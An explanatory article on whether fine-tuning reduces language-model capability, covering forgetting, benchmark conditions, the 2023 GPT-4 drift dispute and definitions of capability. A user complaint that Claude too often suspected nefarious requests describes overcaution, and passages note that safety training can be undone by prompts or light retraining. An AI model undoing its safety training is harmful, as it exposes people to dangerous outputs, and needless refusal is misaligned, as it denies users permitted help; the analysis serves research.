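# Does fine-tuning make a language model less capable? Task performance and general competence

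## How language models are trained and why fine-tuning can lower scores

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further, on example answers or with rewards, so that it follows instructions, refuses certain requests or gets better at a kind of work such as programming. Fine-tuned models often score lower on some tests than the models they were made from, and people then say that the model has become dumber. That can mean several things, and evidence that supports one of them often does little to support another.

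### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or a fragment of a word. At each position in the training text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The penalty for a token that the model gave probability $p$ is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats for a probability of 0.01. The pretraining loss is the average penalty over text like the training text. Pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

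In Lambert's example, a base model and a fine-tuned version of it both received the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a page of such facts might. The fine-tuned version, Tülu 3 405B, answered in a full sentence, added Bush's dates in office and stopped. Both models produced the fact, but the base model's rambling answer may well be the better prediction of how a web page would continue.

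### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. People or another model write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model being trained learns to imitate them by predicting each token, with the same penalty as in pretraining. By Lambert's count, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 such examples in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024.

Reinforcement learning from human preferences suits qualities that people recognise easily and can't write down as a rule, such as tact. Raters compare two answers to one prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score $r$. The main model then writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In Lambert's notation the quantity to maximise is

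$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training, $\pi$, have moved from those of the model it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The brake is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a model that chases its score too hard ends up with answers that score well and read badly. Practice is shifting here. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes replacing the usual reward model with a model that grades answers against written rubrics.

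When a program can check the answer, training doesn't need a model of human preferences. The trainer compares the final number in a maths problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and an attempt's tokens become more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. *MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems per training step. The model must already succeed sometimes, because if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Xiaomi's team filtered such problems out.

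### How much ability fine-tuning adds

For some years the common view was that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's style. LIMA, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and afterwards learns only which format to use when responding to people. Lambert still thinks that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, but he treats it as an open question whether reinforcement learning at today's scale teaches new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had.

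Developers' budgets suggest that they expect a lot from the later stages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports a post-training budget above 10 percent of the pretraining cost. A year earlier, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), everything after pretraining and context extension took 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, under 0.2 percent. That figure presumably leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from which V3 learned in this stage. Pretraining still takes most of the GPU hours in some projects, including the fully open model documented in *Olmo 3* (2025).

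Fine-tuning can produce large gains. In *MiMo-V2.6*, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's from 48.7 to 65.7. Both had already been trained on transcripts of agents at work and had a short round of imitation, so the figures measure only what reinforcement learning added and are little guide to the raw base model's ability. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), however, reinforcement learning mainly raised the chance of solving a problem on the first try, while success over many tries depended more on the scale of pretraining. Still, one can no longer assume that the base model is more capable and that fine-tuning only reduces its abilities.

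### Why training on one task can disturb another

A neural network has no separate compartment for French and another for arithmetic. The same weights take part in both. Suppose a developer trains a model on a new task B, and it could already do task A. Each training step changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla L_B(\theta)$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on task B, the gradient $\nabla L_B$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Task A appears nowhere in the formula. For a small step, the loss on A changes by roughly $-\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$. If the two tasks pull the weights in similar directions, A improves along with B. If they pull in opposite directions, A gets worse. Many steps, or large ones, can carry the weights far enough that performance on A collapses, and researchers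 have called this catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same update rule and concludes that the knowledge behind task A is destroyed. The formula doesn't establish this. A higher loss on A means the model now does worse on A, but a better prompt or a few examples might still bring the ability back.

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when the training data is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a toy linear classifier with one-token answers, trained on examples that are all correct but favour one way of expressing the answer. Fitting that preference moves the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning avoids this source of damage in the same model. Something similar happens in a real network. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model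 adapted to science questions, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that training by imitation taught the new task faster than reinforcement learning but did more damage to the internal circuits behind older abilities.

Researchers now dispute how much of this is inherent in imitation. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used different settings to train Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools. The settings that gave the best tool-use score caused severe forgetting. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a suite of earlier abilities. They argue that much of the forgetting in earlier comparisons came from choosing settings only by their score on the new task. They don't claim that the trade-off disappears, since higher learning rates still tended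 to bring more forgetting.

Developers have other ways to limit the damage. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay, which mixes older training data into the new set, and *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a KL penalty like the one above also reduces forgetting in imitation training. Sometimes fine-tuning does hardly any damage. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), imitation training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on operations-research problems barely changed its score on a Chinese general-knowledge test (93.88 before, 93.75 after) and raised its score on a coding test from 55 to 72.

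### What goes into a test score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score depends on the test conditions, and several of these matter a lot when a comparison includes a base model.

The prompt is the text the model receives. It may include few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the real one. A base model can pick up the expected format from these examples by continuing the pattern. Fine-tuned chat models usually receive prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model may have seen few or no such markers in training, and a chat model tested without them receives prompts in a different format from the one used in its fine-tuning.

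Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token.

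The tables in *DeepSeek-V4* list scores for base and finished models, but the test conditions differ too much for the gaps to measure what fine-tuning did. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, the base version of V4-Pro scored 55.2 with 25 solved examples in the prompt. The finished model, sampled at temperature 1.0, scored 45.0 when it answered without reasoning first and 57.9 at its highest reasoning effort. The ten-point drop without reasoning therefore doesn't establish that fine-tuning reduced the model's knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic subjects, the base model scored 73.5, while the finished model scored 82.9 without reasoning and 87.5 at its highest effort.

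### What "the model got dumber" can mean

Everyday complaints are even less specific. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, a column on the technology site Android Authority, writes that the latest Claude models misread his intent more than before and too often suspect him of asking for something nefarious. That may describe his experience fairly, but it is hard to connect to fine-tuning in particular, because a new release can differ from the old one in many other ways. People can also get the impression that a model has become worse when it hasn't changed. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej*, a Polish newspaper article, reports on an analysis of 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models. For identical pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The researchers attribute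 this to people's rising standards.

When something has changed, the complaint could be any of four claims:

1. The model predicts ordinary text less well, so its pretraining loss is higher.
2. It scores lower on a particular task under particular test conditions.
3. It can no longer do the task at all, even with better prompts, more attempts or a little retraining.
4. It is worse at most things, including things it was not tuned for.

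The first claim can be true without the others. A chat model that answers the question about 2006 and stops has moved away from how web pages continue, which may be what its users want. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee a better final model. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that prolonged pretraining makes a model forget more during fine-tuning.

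A lower score doesn't establish the third claim. On the factual quiz, for example, changing the reasoning mode shifted the score by almost 13 points. A good score on the new task doesn't rule out damage elsewhere, either. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. One run finished with a good score on tool use, 64.26 percent, but the model had forgotten much of the science and lost some general ability.

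Testing the fourth claim requires a wide range of tests, and the result depends on which ones are averaged. The suite that Joshi and colleagues used has nine categories. Seven cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and the other two measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmful requests. A model that became more willing to answer dangerous questions would lose points on that suite even if it were just as capable as before.

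Which claim matters depends on who is asking. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts needs the second claim, tested on contracts, and has little use for the pretraining loss. A developer deciding how much safety training to do wants to know whether the alignment tax, the performance lost to that training, affects a few tasks or nearly all of them. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to remove its knowledge of dangerous chemistry, and then sees its chemistry score fall, depends mostly on the third claim, because if the knowledge returns after a few examples, the fine-tuning didn't remove it.

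## What it means for a model to have a capability

In July 2023 three computer scientists reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, had become far worse at recognising prime numbers over three months. News outlets asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Two critics replied that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nobody had shown that its capability had fallen. The two sides hardly disputed the measurements, and much of their disagreement was about what "capability" means.

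### The dispute over GPT-4

OpenAI kept dated snapshots of its models available to programmers, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, could put identical questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. One test in the first version of their paper asked whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17077, was prime, and told the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. The average answer shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four, because the June snapshot skipped the working and just answered no. In another test, they submitted GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, to the site's automatic judge. It accepted 52 percent of the March answers and 10 percent of the June ones.

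In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University start from the view that a model gets its capabilities in pretraining, which a developer never repeats because it takes so long and costs so much. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it affects how the model responds to a given prompt. On that view, behaviour should change a lot from month to month and capability hardly at all. The premise that capabilities come from pretraining was common in 2023 and looks weaker now that some developers spend much more on the later stages of training.

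Narayanan and Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the arithmetic test were prime, so a model would get full marks by always answering yes and none by always answering no. They ran the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves). The March snapshot called nearly all of them prime, and the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite. The March snapshot wrote out its working but mostly didn't do the checks it described. In one answer, it listed the primes it would have to check as divisors of 19997 and declared that none of them divided it, without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both snapshots were guessing and that only the preferred guess had changed. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor speculated that fine-tuning data with fewer primes in it could have moved the default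 answer from yes to no.

On the programming test, the June snapshot had started to wrap its code in formatting marks that make code display neatly in a chat window. LeetCode's judge rejects submissions that contain anything besides code, and Chen and colleagues hadn't checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper. They added 500 uniformly drawn composite numbers to the 500 primes and reran the programming answers after stripping out everything that wasn't code.

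| GPT-4's score, in percent | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes, told to think step by step (first version) | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| 500 primes and 500 composites, told to think step by step (revision) | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| The same 1,000 numbers, without that instruction (revision) | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| 50 programming problems, answers as written (both versions) | 52 | 10 |
| The same answers with non-code text removed (revision) | 52 | 70 |

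The objection about code holds fully. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reports that correcting for the formatting turned a fall of 42 points into a gain of 18. The paper still treats the formatting as a fault, because the prompt had asked for code only and the formatting would break a program that received the model's answers directly. That is a fair complaint about the product, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

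The objection about primes is partly right, since it explains the 2.4 percent. On a balanced test, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent, and the June snapshot's 51.1 is close to that. The March snapshot's 84 is far above it, so Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the models were equally awful can't be right for the revised test. The difference probably lies in which composites each team used. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to stop a model from taking shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Their numbers ran from 1,000 to 20,000. About 95 percent of the composites in that range have such a factor, and about two thirds are even or end in 5. A model that called every number that is even or ends in 5 composite, and every other number prime, would score about 84 percent on 500 primes and 500 composites drawn uniformly from this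 range. GPT-4 need not have followed any such rule, but a score of 84 is poor evidence that it could test whether a number is prime.

Most of the gap between March and June also depended on one instruction. Without the request to think step by step, the March snapshot's accuracy fell to 59.6 percent, while the June snapshot's did not change. The instruction mattered in a similar way when Chen and colleagues asked the models to count happy numbers. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1.) Accuracy fell from 83.6 percent in March to 35.2 percent in June with the instruction, but rose slightly, from 27 percent to 32 percent, without it. So the June snapshot had largely stopped benefiting from a request to reason. That is a change in behaviour, as the critics said, and it made the model worse at these tasks under these prompts, as the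 paper said. These results don't show whether a different wording would have restored the reasoning.

Zou told Scientific American that it is very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a frustrated user takes little comfort from hearing that an ability still exists but now needs a different prompt.

### Whether "the model" includes the software around it

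Chen and colleagues at least knew which snapshot they were testing, but a daily chatbot user who finds it worse this week doesn't. Besides the weights, the answers that person sees depend on a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation), settings such as the temperature or the amount of reasoning, the program that picks each token from the model's probabilities, and the servers that run the whole system. A fault in any of these can make the answers worse even though the weights haven't changed.

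Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of faults like these. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a wave of complaints from August and September of that year to three bugs. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bug affected some people much more than others. Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, so some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters.

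The remaining bug is the most instructive about capability, because the fault was in the software that selects tokens from the model's output and not in the weights. To choose a token quickly, this software used an approximate method of finding the most probable candidates. Under certain conditions, a compiler fault made the method return wrong results, sometimes excluding the most probable token. The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next.

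The second account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. A few weeks later, it introduced a bug while trying to save money on idle sessions. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but it kept deleting it on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Then, on April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to use no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the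 instruction.

Anthropic shipped that line together with a new model, Opus 4.7. The same line also lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by 3 percent, though a user who got worse code that week would naturally have blamed the new weights.

Both accounts come from the company whose product was at fault, and outsiders can only partly check them. InfoQ (2026), a news site for programmers, describes an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files by Stella Laurenzo, a user. She found that the assistant had shifted from reading the code first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ, these symptoms closely match Anthropic's explanation, though the company's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

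"The model" can mean the weights alone or the whole system behind the chat window. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the choice as largely a matter of convention and propose a rule for making it. Whatever stays fixed across all the evaluations one cares about can count as part of the model, and whatever varies is a background condition. They apply the rule strictly and identify a language model with the function from input tokens to next-token scores that its weights compute, so even the sampling method is a background condition. A customer who can reach Claude only through Claude Code might reasonably count more of the product as the model, and for that customer the product did get worse in March 2026. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a question about its effects has to take the weights as the model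 and treat everything else as background conditions.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky made a well-known distinction between competence and performance in language, which Harding and Sharadin apply more broadly. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, but he may fail in a badly lit room or when he is distracted. His performance suffers while his competence is unchanged, because competence consists of facts about how his mind works, and these don't include the lighting.

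A language model can fail at a task it is capable of because the prompt or sampling method is unsuitable. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment in which a model did significantly better on abstract visual puzzles when the experimenters changed only how the text was split into tokens. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a single wrong answer may also result from an ambiguous question, an unlucky sample, or an error by the program that extracts the final answer. The paper therefore looks for stable patterns across groups of similar questions.

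If a model can have an ability without showing it, anyone who wants to believe the ability is still there can blame each failure on a bad prompt. A useful definition of capability therefore has to specify which successes and failures count as evidence.

### Reliable success

Harding and Sharadin build their definition by repairing a bad one, in which we ask the model a single question and conclude that it has the ability if and only if it answers correctly.

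A model can get a right answer by luck, so one success doesn't show that it has a capability. In one thought experiment, a program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random, each with the same probability. It could produce any text that a language model can. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, it will answer "57" to a sum about once in 100,000 tries, but nobody would conclude that it can add. Having a capability therefore requires success across a range of suitable questions, and the more reliable the success, the better the evidence.

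*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a problem with a given amount of computing. The model counts as capable above the higher threshold, $\delta$, and success is practically impossible below the lower one, $\epsilon$, which is close to zero. Between them, the model sometimes solves the problem, but the definition doesn't treat occasional success as a stable capability. The choice of $\delta$ depends on the purpose. Harding and Sharadin remark that with a harmful ability, such as producing hate speech, one may worry about a model that does it in any situation at all.

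There is also the question of what the success rate is an average over. In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a capability is present if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[m(M; q, p)\right] \ge \tau$$

where $m$ is the score of model $M$ on question $q$ with prompt wording $p$. The score has to stay clearly above the baseline $\tau$ and survive small changes of wording. This averages over prompts as well as questions. Harding and Sharadin require only that there be some set of background conditions under which the model succeeds reliably. The two can disagree badly. Take a model that solves 90 percent of problems with one wording and 10 percent with each of nine others. Its average is 18 percent, which is below chance on a four-option test, while with the best wording it is very good.

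Fine-tuning can change how much a model's performance depends on the wording of the prompt, so whether one reports a loss sometimes depends on whether one uses the average score across wordings or the score for the best wording. The average is a better guide to what people will get if they type whatever comes to mind, while the best score is a better guide to what the weights can still do. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if it needs the right prompt or some steering to appear, and absent if the model would have to learn it by training.

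### Success by coincidence

Reliable success under some conditions is still not enough for Harding and Sharadin. Kevin may sort a whole roomful of vases correctly because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels. Or he may be separating the shabby vases from the well-preserved ones, and in this room the shabby ones happen to be the fakes. In either case, he has not shown that he can detect forgeries.

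Their example for language models is the sum 23 + 34. Suppose a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum, and the model replies 57. Or suppose the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, and it happens to produce 57. Both replies are correct, but neither is evidence that the model can add.

Real tests have the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three crude rules explained much of that success. One was to answer yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. When researchers wrote new examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of questions about cause and effect.

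The conditional analysis of model abilities repairs this by adding a condition about what the model is doing. On this analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the output succeeds. In shorthand, the model "tries" to do the task, which doesn't imply that it has a will or an intention.

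Two kinds of change to the input test whether a model is trying in this sense. A relevant change alters the question, for instance from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, and the answer should change. An irrelevant change alters only the phrasing, for instance to "the sum of 23 and 34", and the answer should stay the same. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first test because it still replies 57. A model that outputs a random number fails the second because its reply will usually be different. A model that passes both tests but gets the sum wrong has tried and failed, which counts against its having the capability.

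The choice of changes matters a great deal. If we replace 17077, which is prime, with 17078, a model that looks only at the last digit will correctly change its answer and appear to be testing for primality. If we replace it with 17079, which is divisible by 3, the same model will still output "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor used relevant changes of this more demanding kind, replacing primes with composites that have no small factors.

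Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and write many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling methods.
3. Run every question through the model under each set.
4. Check each output for trying, with a test fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that fail.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain.

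The fourth step is unusual and carries a risk. If an evaluator discards 990 of 1,000 outputs and the model does well on the other ten, the result means little. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this and advise caution whenever a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also admit that half the test cannot be used for translation, where nearly every change to the input is relevant, and that no test of behaviour can separate two processes that always give the same outputs. Researchers would have to look inside the model to tell such processes apart.

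### Abilities that something is blocking

Harding and Sharadin apply this analysis to safety training. They think reinforcement learning from human preferences makes a model try to do certain things less often, such as write hate speech, but mostly doesn't change how well it would succeed if it tried. They point out that this training changes the weights little compared with pretraining, that it penalises large departures from the original model's output, and that a clever prompt or a little further fine-tuning can undo it.

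These reasons are decent for refusals but weaker for other kinds of fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin themselves make their claim only for most capabilities, and the tool-use experiments by Joshi and colleagues showed that imitation training with a high learning rate can badly damage unrelated abilities.

Philosophers call an ability "masked" when something prevents it from showing. If a vase is wrapped in thick bubble wrap, you can't break it now, but you still have the general ability to break vases. Similarly, a baseball player may be able to hit home runs even if he can't hit one off the next pitch. Harding and Sharadin call the general sort of ability "generic" and cite John Maier and Kadri Vihvelin among the philosophers who have written about such distinctions.

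A content filter that stopped every piece of malware before the user saw it would mask a language model's ability to write malware. The model and filter together couldn't produce malware in that product, but the model would still have the general ability. When Anthropic's system deleted a model's reasoning history, it also masked the model's ability, though by accident, and the earlier performance returned once engineers stopped the deletion. Fine-tuning is harder to describe as a mask because whatever blocks the ability is now in the weights themselves, so there is no separate part to remove.

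Harding and Sharadin raise a hard case for their own conditional analysis. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that if the model tried, it would succeed. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, but under the analysis the model still has it. Philosophers have discussed the human version for decades, using examples such as a person who can dance but flails about when she tries to because she gets so nervous. The proposed repair is to require that the attempt be practically available, which Harding and Sharadin would measure by how probable it is that the model produces an output of that kind. But that probability depends on the prompt, and on how long someone is prepared to look for a good one, so the analysis needs a limit on the search, which it doesn't supply.

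### Definition by elicitation

A more practical definition appears in the 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The team had noticed that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even though it could do better. To make this claim precise, they had to define "could". They counted a model as capable of a task if it had even a latent capacity for it. For instance, a model qualified if a better prompt, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining had used, got it to do the task, provided that the method drew on what was already in the model and didn't add anything new. Beth Barnes relied on much the same idea in a 2021 post calling for research on how to evaluate alignment.

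This definition is appealing because experimenters can test for an ability by trying to elicit it. It also covers a model trained to refuse every request for hate speech. If training on a hundred examples is enough to make that model write hate speech again, it had the ability all along, even if no prompt could elicit it.

The proviso is the weak point because applying it requires knowing whether a method draws out an old ability or adds a new one, which is very close to what the definition was supposed to settle. Without the proviso, however, the definition would count abilities that training adds as ones the model already had. With enough of the right data, a developer can retrain a damaged model to do anything the original could, or at the extreme simply overwrite the new weights with the old ones, so no capability would ever count as lost. By the same reasoning, a freshly initialised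 network that has not been trained on any text would count as already able to speak French.

"Far less data than pretraining" doesn't set much of a limit either. A model pretrained on 5 trillion tokens could be fine-tuned on a thousandth of that, or 5 billion tokens. At 100,000 tokens a book, that is 50,000 books, and the model could learn a good deal from them that it had never known. Prompts also need a limit, because a long enough prompt can contain a textbook. The number of attempts needs one too, because if UNIFORM gets unlimited tries and we accept its first correct answer, it counts as able to add.

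A claim that a model has or lacks an ability needs to specify how many prompts, attempts and training examples the experimenter may use before giving up. These limits should be too low to teach the ability from nothing. The experimenter can check this by applying the same limits to a similar model that never had the ability. For example, if a hundred training examples restore one model's French but leave a model that never knew French still unable to use it, the examples didn't teach the first model French.

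In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin say they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. They therefore treat the fine-tuned model as a second model, so light retraining can provide only indirect evidence about the original. They still accept that evidence, and suggest that the amount of computation needed to bring out an ability could measure how hard it is to elicit.

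If they are right that the original and the fine-tuned model are two different models, then "the model lost its French" loosely means that the original could speak French within a certain budget and its successor can't within the same budget. They argue that a fair comparison should test each model under the conditions in which it does best, even if the prompts differ, since a prompt that suits one may hinder the other.

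### A working definition

Putting these pieces together, a model $M$ is capable of a task $T$, under conditions $C$, with elicitation budget $E$ and reliability threshold $\tau$, if

$$\max_{e \in E} \; \Pr_{q \sim T}\left[\,M \text{ succeeds on } q \text{ under } C \text{ with elicitation } e\,\right] \ge \tau$$

Here $q$ is a fresh question from the task, $C$ is everything the experimenter holds fixed, such as the permitted tools and the length of the answer, and $e$ is any elicitation method the budget allows. The success must also pass a check like Harding and Sharadin's, so that memorised answers and lucky shortcuts don't count.

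The definition is deliberately relative, so the same model can lack an ability by a buyer's standard and have it by a developer's. For a buyer who wants contracts summarised and won't retrain the model, the budget is small and the threshold is high. If a developer has tried to remove dangerous chemistry from a model and then publishes the weights, the budget should include many training examples, because strangers can fine-tune the model. The threshold should be low, because even one working recipe is unacceptable.

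Getting a model to do a task within the budget shows that it is capable of the task. If nobody has managed this, a better prompt may still exist, so researchers can only report what they tried and can't conclude that the model is incapable.

Whether GPT-4 lost a capability between its March and June snapshots depends on how the task and threshold are defined. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 with no factor below 30 is prime, with no calculator, one attempt per number, no retraining and a threshold of 90 percent. In Narayanan and Kapoor's tests, the March snapshot called almost all such numbers prime, including the composite ones. It very probably lacked this capability under the prompts they used, in which case the June snapshot had none to lose. Suppose instead that the task is to sort primes from ordinary composites, most of which have a small factor,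 and the threshold is 80 percent. The March snapshot then passes and the June snapshot fails with both prompts in the revised paper, but two prompts are very few to try before concluding that the capability is gone.

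## Predicting text and being useful

Pretraining trains a model on one task, predicting text, and fine-tuning usually makes the model worse at it. Text prediction is a task like any other, so the model has become less capable in that respect, but people usually want to know whether it has become worse at anything else. The pretraining loss covers every subject that people write about, but it is an unreliable measure of general competence because it can rise a long way while the model's answers stay the same or get better.

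### Why fine-tuning raises the loss

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that token $x$ really comes next at some point in human writing, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The average penalty at that point splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence of the model from the text}}$$

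The pretraining loss is the average of this over all positions. The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so the entropy is above zero, and training cannot lower it. The divergence is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every token.

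Pretraining pushes the divergence towards zero. Once a model is close to that point, almost any noticeable change to its probabilities raises the loss, whatever its purpose, though small changes raise it only slightly. Suppose people choose one continuation 60% of the time and another 40%, and the model matches them. If the model moves to 65% and 35%, the loss rises by 0.005 nats, but if it moves to 80% and 20%, the loss rises by 0.105 nats.

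Real base models have not reached the minimum, so training on more text would still improve them. But fine-tuning moves them away from $p$ by design.

### What reward training aims for

Reward training, as described earlier, maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model. If the model could set the probability of every answer freely, the best it could do would be

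$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the quantity to maximise as $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at its highest, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, each answer keeps its old probability as a starting point, and training multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

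Suppose that people answer a certain question correctly 60 percent of the time and that the base model matches them exactly. Its loss on their answers is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673 \text{ nats}$$

and all of that is entropy. A developer now trains the model with a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one and $\beta = 0.5$. The right answer gets a weight of $0.6 \times e^{2} = 4.43$ and the wrong one keeps its 0.4, so the tuned model answers correctly with probability $4.43/4.83$, or 92 percent. On the same human answers, its loss is

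$$-0.6\ln 0.917 - 0.4\ln 0.083 = 1.049 \text{ nats}$$

The loss has risen by more than half, almost entirely because the model now gives little probability to the mistake that 40 percent of people make. The model has become better at answering the question but worse at predicting what people will answer. A benchmark that takes only the most likely answer would show no change, because the right answer was already the most likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss would reach 4.16 nats, six times its starting value, and the most likely answer would still be the same.

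The model's most likely answer does change on questions that most people get wrong. If 30 percent of people know the right answer and the base model gives it equally often, the same training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the model's chance of being right to 76 percent. On such questions, a model that predicts what people write more accurately gives worse advice, because it repeats their common mistakes.

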